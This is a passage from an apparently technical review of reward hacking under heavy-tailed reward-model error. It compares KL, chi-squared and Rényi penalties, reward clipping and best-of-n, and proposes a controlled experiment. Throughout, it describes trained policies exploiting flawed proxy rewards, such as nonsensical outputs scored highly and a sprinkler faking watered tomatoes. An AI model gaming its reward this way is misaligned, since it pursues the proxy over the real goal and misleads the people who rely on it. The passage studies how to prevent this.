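Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that a light tail doesn't guarantee that best-of-n will select a correct response. The outcome depends on how the highest-scoring correct responses compare with the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If both groups have normally distributed rewards, best-of-n can favor incorrect responses at large n even when their average reward is lower, provided their variance is large enough. For example, suppose correct and incorrect responses are equally common, with correct rewards having mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and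 incorrect rewards having mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Among responses with a reward above 4, incorrect ones are about 17 times as common. Yano and Ishibashi report that scores from real reward models are consistent with their theory.

Later measurements do not give a Pareto index for reward models either. Zhang and colleagues write that widely used open reward models often appear roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they create heavy tails artificially for their training runs. Two other papers from 2026 apply tail estimators to the scores given to language model outputs, and both show how easily such estimates can mislead.

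Zhou had four language models complete 30,000 prompts each and scored the completions with Detoxify, a classifier that outputs a probability of toxicity. Estimates of ξ from the top 5% of scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. Taken literally, three of the estimates imply a finite mean and infinite variance, and the fourth implies an infinite mean, but probabilities cannot exceed 1, so their mean and variance must be finite. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the fitted distribution for three of the models. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and used the top 1% of scores, the test did not reject any of the four fits, and the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails.

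The estimates of ξ also depended on sample size. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts and only 100 extreme values, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference with and without noise was 0.009. The estimates varied with the threshold too, and at one of five thresholds two models appeared to have clearly different tails. Zhou considers Kwa and colleagues' light-tailed reading consistent with these results, but notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution or check how stable its parameters were.

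In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) measure reward models by scaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and applying a version of the Hill estimator to the gap between each reward r and the maximum. The result is the ordinary Hill estimate for 1/(1 − r), so a large value means that many responses score close to the maximum. They call this a heavy tail, but it is unrelated to rare, enormous scores, so it is not the index that matters here.

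Their estimates varied widely across 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each, and Hsu and colleagues use them to choose a divergence between KL and chi-squared for each prompt. Each estimate uses about the top √N of N responses, which is 32 here, so its standard error is roughly 18% of its value. If Pareto indices vary between prompts in the same way, a pooled sample will hide the variation, because its far tail reflects only the prompts with the heaviest tails. With an order of divergence that suits most prompts, the penalized objective could then have no optimum for a few others.

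### Clipping and transforming the reward

A designer who suspects a heavy tail can change the reward instead of the divergence. The simplest change is to clip the reward, replacing every value above a level c with c. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy then approaches the base policy conditioned on U ≥ c, rather than favoring ever larger errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same happens under a Rényi budget once the budget reaches log(1/m), where m is the base policy's probability of producing the highest reward.

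In the example with independent error of index 1.5, a clip at c = 2 gives a true gain of 0.68 in this limit, under both KL and chi-squared. Without a clip, no weight β gives a chi-squared policy a true gain of more than about 0.37. But raising the clip to 10 lowers the limiting gain to 0.15, and raising it to 100 lowers the gain to 0.015. To be useful, the clip has to lie within the range of ordinary rewards.

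The clipping level matters even more when error depends on utility. In the earlier example with unbiased error of index 3, every good output has a reward of exactly 1. As β goes to zero, clipping at 1 gives a true gain of 0.95, but clipping at any higher level gives −1 because only bad outputs then reach the maximum. Kruse and colleagues make a similar objection in risk management, where other researchers had proposed truncating heavy-tailed loss models, that the truncation level is always somewhat arbitrary.

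Smoother transformations, such as the logarithm, avoid a hard ceiling, and taking the logarithm of the reward gives polynomial weights under an ordinary KL penalty. If U is positive, a KL penalty on log U gives weights proportional to exp((log U)/β) = U^(1/β), and an optimum exists whenever 1/β is less than the tail index of U. With β = 1 and no cut-off, the policy in the independent example is exactly w = U/3, which is also the policy that a chi-squared penalty on U approaches as T grows.

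A more drastic option is to use only the rank of each reward, as best-of-n already does. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that applying a strictly increasing function to the reward doesn't change which response best-of-n selects. For continuous rewards, best-of-2 is also the chi-squared optimum with β = 1/2 when the reward is the fraction of base-policy outputs that score lower.

In the independent example, best-of-2 has a chi-squared divergence of 1/3 and a true gain of about 0.37, whether T is 10^4 or 10^8. Optimizing the raw reward with a larger budget of 0.5 gives a true gain of only 0.042 when T is 10^4 and 0.004 when T is 10^8, because a few enormous scores use up nearly all of the budget. Best-of-2 avoids this because it uses only the ranks of the scores.

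All these changes discard information about magnitude, which is harmless if the extreme values are errors. Kwa and colleagues mention reinforcement learning on Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

But if the true utility is itself heavy-tailed, clipping introduces a new error. Their example is a trading agent whose reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a clipped reward has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. If profits followed a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 1.5, clipping the reward at 10 would remove about 21% of the average profit, and the agent would treat profits of 10 and a million as equally good.

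## What training experiments show

Training experiments mostly favour chi-squared and Rényi penalties over KL, and they show that a stronger penalty can make training more stable. None of those discussed here used an error with a known Pareto tail, so they do not show whether the tail index matters in the way the theory predicts. Calculations without a named source are derivations the reader can check.

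### Rewards raised to a power

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on example dialogues. They then trained it using a proxy reward from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which had been trained on human comparisons. A stronger reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, used only to score the results, stood in for true utility.

The researchers trained the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sampling four completions of each prompt and favouring those that scored better than the rest of the group. The penalty was a Rényi divergence of order 1 (KL) to 10, always with β = 1. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps, and the researchers evaluated the policy on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps.

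To create heavy tails, they standardized the proxy score r using a sample from the base policy and replaced it with sign(r)·|r|^κ, where κ was 1, 6, 8 or 10. This preserves the ranking of completions but exaggerates extreme scores. At κ = 8, a score of 1 stays 1, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

Under KL with κ above 1, the evaluator's score rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. At orders 2 to 10, the evaluator's score rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues conclude that higher orders keep the proxy reward consistent with the stronger evaluator's score because they penalize large density ratios more heavily.

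### How heavy the transformed tails are

If the standardized scores are roughly normal, the transformed rewards have sub-Weibull tails with θ = 2/κ, between 1/3 and 1/5 for the larger powers, so all their moments are finite. No run therefore tests a Pareto tail or an infinite second moment, which is where chi-squared should fail.

However, these tails can resemble a Pareto tail over a limited range. The slope of log Pr(U > t) against log t gives a local tail index at each reward level. The local indices for powers of a standard normal score are as follows.

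| Power κ | One-in-a-thousand level | One-in-ten-thousand level | One-in-a-million level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

A run of 1,500 steps with a batch size of eight generates 12,000 completions if the batch counts completions, or 48,000 if it counts prompts. At powers 8 and 10, most of training therefore happens in a range where the local index is below 2. These runs are closer to the dangerous Pareto case than their finite moments suggest, but they cannot locate a boundary at 2 because the index changes along the tail.

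Zhang and colleagues compared the rewards with a normal distribution in plots and computed the average of exp(s·U) for various s, but they did not estimate a tail index. For the KL run at κ = 8, they report that the transformation raises this average from 1.80 to about 5.8 million at s = −0.4. But a negative s gives the most weight to the lowest rewards, and only the right tail affects whether an optimum exists.

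Even for the left tail, the figure mostly reflects a change of scale. The slope of the logarithm of this average equals a weighted mean of the rewards, and its reported value is −47.5. The eighth power turns a score of about −1.6 into −47.5, so fairly ordinary scores account for the very large increase.

### Whether the penalty explains the stability

The runs subtract the Rényi divergence from the reward. As shown earlier, this leaves the objective without a maximum for every heavy-tailed reward, at any order. Any real reward model has a largest output, but the penalty is still tiny compared with the reward. If the original score is standard normal, its eighth power has a standard deviation of about 1,400, while β is 1. At order 2, the best reward for a given divergence then grows faster than the penalty at every divergence, so the objective has no local peak where training could settle.

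The levelling-off must therefore have another cause, possibly GRPO itself. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four, the adjusted reward cannot exceed about 1.7, however large the raw reward is.

For example, scores of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 become about 1.5, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.2 after this adjustment. Raising them to the eighth power first gives 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Unless Zhang and colleagues changed this step, the transformation mainly removed ordinary differences in quality from the training signal, and the policy never received the unlimited rewards that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

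Another possible explanation is the strength of the penalty. The Rényi divergence between two fixed policies rises with its order, so β = 1 gives a stronger penalty at order 10 than under KL. The size of the difference depends on how the policy changes.

| Change to the base policy | KL | Order 2 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of outputs 10% likelier, half 10% less likely | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
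| Best-of-16 sampling | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| One-in-a-million exploit used 1% of the time | 0.08 | 4.6 | 8.7 |

The last row shows the protection that a higher order should provide. The first row shows that order 10 also penalizes a small, harmless change nearly ten times as much as KL does. The ratio approaches the order as the change shrinks. Weaker optimization could therefore explain part of the stability, since a policy that moves less may never reach the point where the evaluator's score starts to fall. Running KL with β between 2 and 10 would test this explanation. Unlike the Rényi divergence, the power divergence D_p has the same size at every order for small changes.

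Plotting the evaluator's score against the proxy reward helps compare the penalties only if the higher-order runs reached the proxy rewards at which the KL run's score began to decline. Plots against divergence are comparable only if all runs use the same divergence on the axis. The researchers also estimated the Rényi divergence on only 16 prompts. If they sampled one completion per prompt, an exploit used 1% of the time would be absent from 85% of samples of that size.

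The evaluator is itself a model. Zhang and colleagues report that it agrees with human judgements better than the proxy does, but the two may share errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error would look successful. Laidlaw and colleagues decided not to train a language model on the reward model they treated as the truth, because with enough optimization the policy could exploit that model too.

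### Added noise and exploitable reward models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Weibull noise added to the proxy reward, using shape parameters from 0.2 to 0.5. The evaluator's score again rose and levelled off with penalties of order 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They did no KL run for comparison, so this result does not show that the order of the penalty was the cause.

The noise also differs from the error in the theory because a policy cannot exploit it. It is redrawn each time and averages zero for each prompt and completion, so it doesn't change the expected reward of any text or the optimal policy. The experiment therefore tests whether training tolerates erratic feedback, a useful property that does not require resistance to Goodhart's law.

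In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with real flaws. It has 8 billion parameters and gives abnormally high scores to some nonsensical outputs. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters against it and monitored quality with a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the optimized reward kept rising while the monitor's score rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and gradually stabilized.

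This is the most realistic of the three experiments because the errors came from the reward model rather than a formula. It also used β = 1 at every order, so the same doubt about penalty strength applies. Zhang and colleagues found a heavier right tail under KL than at order 4, but they measured the rewards of policies already trained under each penalty. Whether an optimum exists depends on the base policy's tail index, which this measurement does not establish.

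### Chi-squared against KL in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues gave KL a fairer test by trying many penalty weights for each divergence. Besides the highway simulation, they used four other environments:

- a pandemic simulation, where the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy ignores some political costs
- a simulation of diabetes patients, where the policy administers insulin and the proxy gives priority to saving money on it
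- a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a sprinkler makes all of them look watered
- RLHF, with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters, a proxy of 70 million and an evaluator of 8 billion.

The next table shows the median true reward over five training runs at the best weight for each penalty. The penalties in the first four rows apply to the occupancy measures of states and actions, and the penalty in the last row applies to whole responses.

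| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Having some penalty matters far more here than which divergence it uses, except in the tomato grid. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalties on action probabilities and on states alone. Chi-squared has the higher median in eight of the 13 comparisons, and KL in the other five. For example, KL does better in the pandemic simulation with a penalty on states alone, at −10.24 against −10.68 for chi-squared.

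Chi-squared's clearer advantage is that it works over a wider range of weights. In the RLHF environment, where the base policy scores 16.37, the medians were as follows.

| Penalty weight | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |

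Chi-squared improves on the base policy at five weights spanning a factor of 100, while KL does so at only two. The table also shows why comparing penalties at a single weight can mislead. At 0.0008, KL appears to fail badly while chi-squared reaches its best result, yet KL nearly matches that result when its weight is about 30 times larger. A comparison at β = 1, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, therefore cannot show whether one penalty is better or the chosen weight merely suits it better.

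Even at its best weight, KL was less reliable than chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues used another language model to compare responses from the trained policy with responses from the base policy. The policies trained with chi-squared won between 52% and 54% of these comparisons in all five runs. With KL, the median was 51.5%, but the policy from one run won only 12%.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the density ratio with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, so that they could apply the penalty in the four simulated environments. The estimates could become extremely large, so the researchers clipped the resulting penalty. In the pandemic simulation, the limit was 0.1, slightly above the proxy reward's standard deviation of 0.08. A clipped penalty, like a divergence of order below one, cannot offset an unbounded reward, whatever its tail. The limits in the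 other simulations were much looser relative to the reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues plotted the joint distribution of proxy and true rewards under each base policy but did not report tail indices. Their results therefore support chi-squared as a practical penalty but do not show that it protects against reward error with a Pareto tail.

### Limited data and worst-case rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues describe Huang and colleagues' work on χPO as primarily theoretical. In that work, errors arise because a fixed set of human comparisons contains too few examples of some responses, so a policy that moves towards those responses relies on poor estimates.

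Chi-squared suits this problem because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward error X under the new policy is at most √((1 + χ²)·E[X²]). The theory behind χPO assumes bounded rewards, so E[X²] is finite and more data can reduce it. Its guarantee therefore does not cover Pareto error and does not involve a tail index.

Liu and colleagues tested their worst-case method in the same five kinds of environment, again with five runs each. They compared it with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, not with KL. The worst-case method produced policies with better worst-case returns and competitive true reward. In the traffic and pandemic environments, Liu and colleagues also sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Their method had higher average returns and lower variance over a wide range of correlations.

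Some of this advantage is built into the test, because the method trains directly on the worst-case return, which is also the main measure of success. Liu and colleagues also excluded trajectories containing behaviour that the base policy never showed, and reported separately how often it occurred. The exclusion is understandable because the worst-case reward has no lower limit for such behaviour, but it leaves out some of the behaviour most likely to involve large errors.

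Their most useful practical finding is that training the older method's density-ratio network more thoroughly made its policies visit these unfamiliar regions much less often. Some failures of a chi-squared penalty may therefore come from a poor estimate of the density ratio w. Improving the estimate can require a lot of data, because the error bound that Liu and colleagues prove shrinks like n^(−1/4) with n samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

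The method also needs an assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues searched for values that gave a good worst-case return and chose, for example, 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. This search does not use the true reward, which Laidlaw and colleagues used to tune their penalty. But the chosen correlation may differ from the real one, and with a Pareto tail even a modest overestimate can be disastrous, as shown earlier. Liu and colleagues did not report tail indices either.

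### The missing experiment

A direct test would use reward errors with known tail indices, some below 2 and some above, and hold the divergence equal across penalties. The following design is a suggestion, not taken from a source.

Each response begins with a tag of 40 binary digits, which the base policy picks at random. Reading the tag as a binary fraction and adding 2^(−40), so that the result is never zero, gives a number R between 0 and 1. The error is X = R^(−1/a), which follows a Pareto distribution with index a, so Pr(X > t) is t^(−a), up to a distant cut-off at 2^(40/a). Each extra zero at the start of the tag raises the reward, so training can move towards extreme errors step by step.

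The rest of the response determines the true utility V, which is +1 if the response follows a formatting instruction and −1 if it does not. The experimenter chooses instructions that the base policy follows half the time on every prompt, which makes the error independent of V. The experimenter knows both the error and V exactly, without needing a second reward model.

The experimenter can match the penalties by adjusting β so that D_p stays at 0.25 for every order, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.25 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.5. As shown earlier, KL and chi-squared can give almost the same true gain when β is fixed. The next table adds KL predictions to the earlier chi-squared figures for a trillion outputs, which imply nearly the same cut-off.

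| Tail index a | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0000002 | 0.004 |
| 1.9 | 0.00001 | 0.09 |
| 2.1 | 0.00004 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.53 |

At a tail index of 1.5, a penalty of order 4 should raise the true gain to about 0.22, compared with 0.004 for chi-squared (order 2). Comparing the two would be the clearest test of the moment condition, because order 4 is high enough for this tail and order 2 is not. Policies with equal D_p can have different KL divergences, so the experimenter should also report each policy's KL and chi-squared divergence.

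The tag makes rare exploits easy to measure. The probability that a policy produces k zeros in a row is the product of k next-token probabilities, so the experimenter can calculate it for each prompt without waiting for the exploit to appear in a sample. Training must use the raw reward, without clipping it or dividing it by a group's standard deviation, and must apply the penalty to whole responses rather than single tokens.

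Some runs should start from the base policy and others from a policy that already produces an extreme tag once in 10,000 responses. A run from the base policy might never find a harmful policy, even if one exists. Starting with the exploit already present tests whether the penalty removes it, regardless of whether training could have discovered it.

A second version would use the earlier unbiased error of index 3, which affects only responses that break the instruction. The chi-squared penalty should then help at small budgets and produce only bad responses at large ones. A third would replace the Pareto error with a lognormal error, scaled so that one draw in a thousand exceeds the same value. If the two errors led to similar policies, the part of the tail that training reaches would matter more than whether the second moment is finite.
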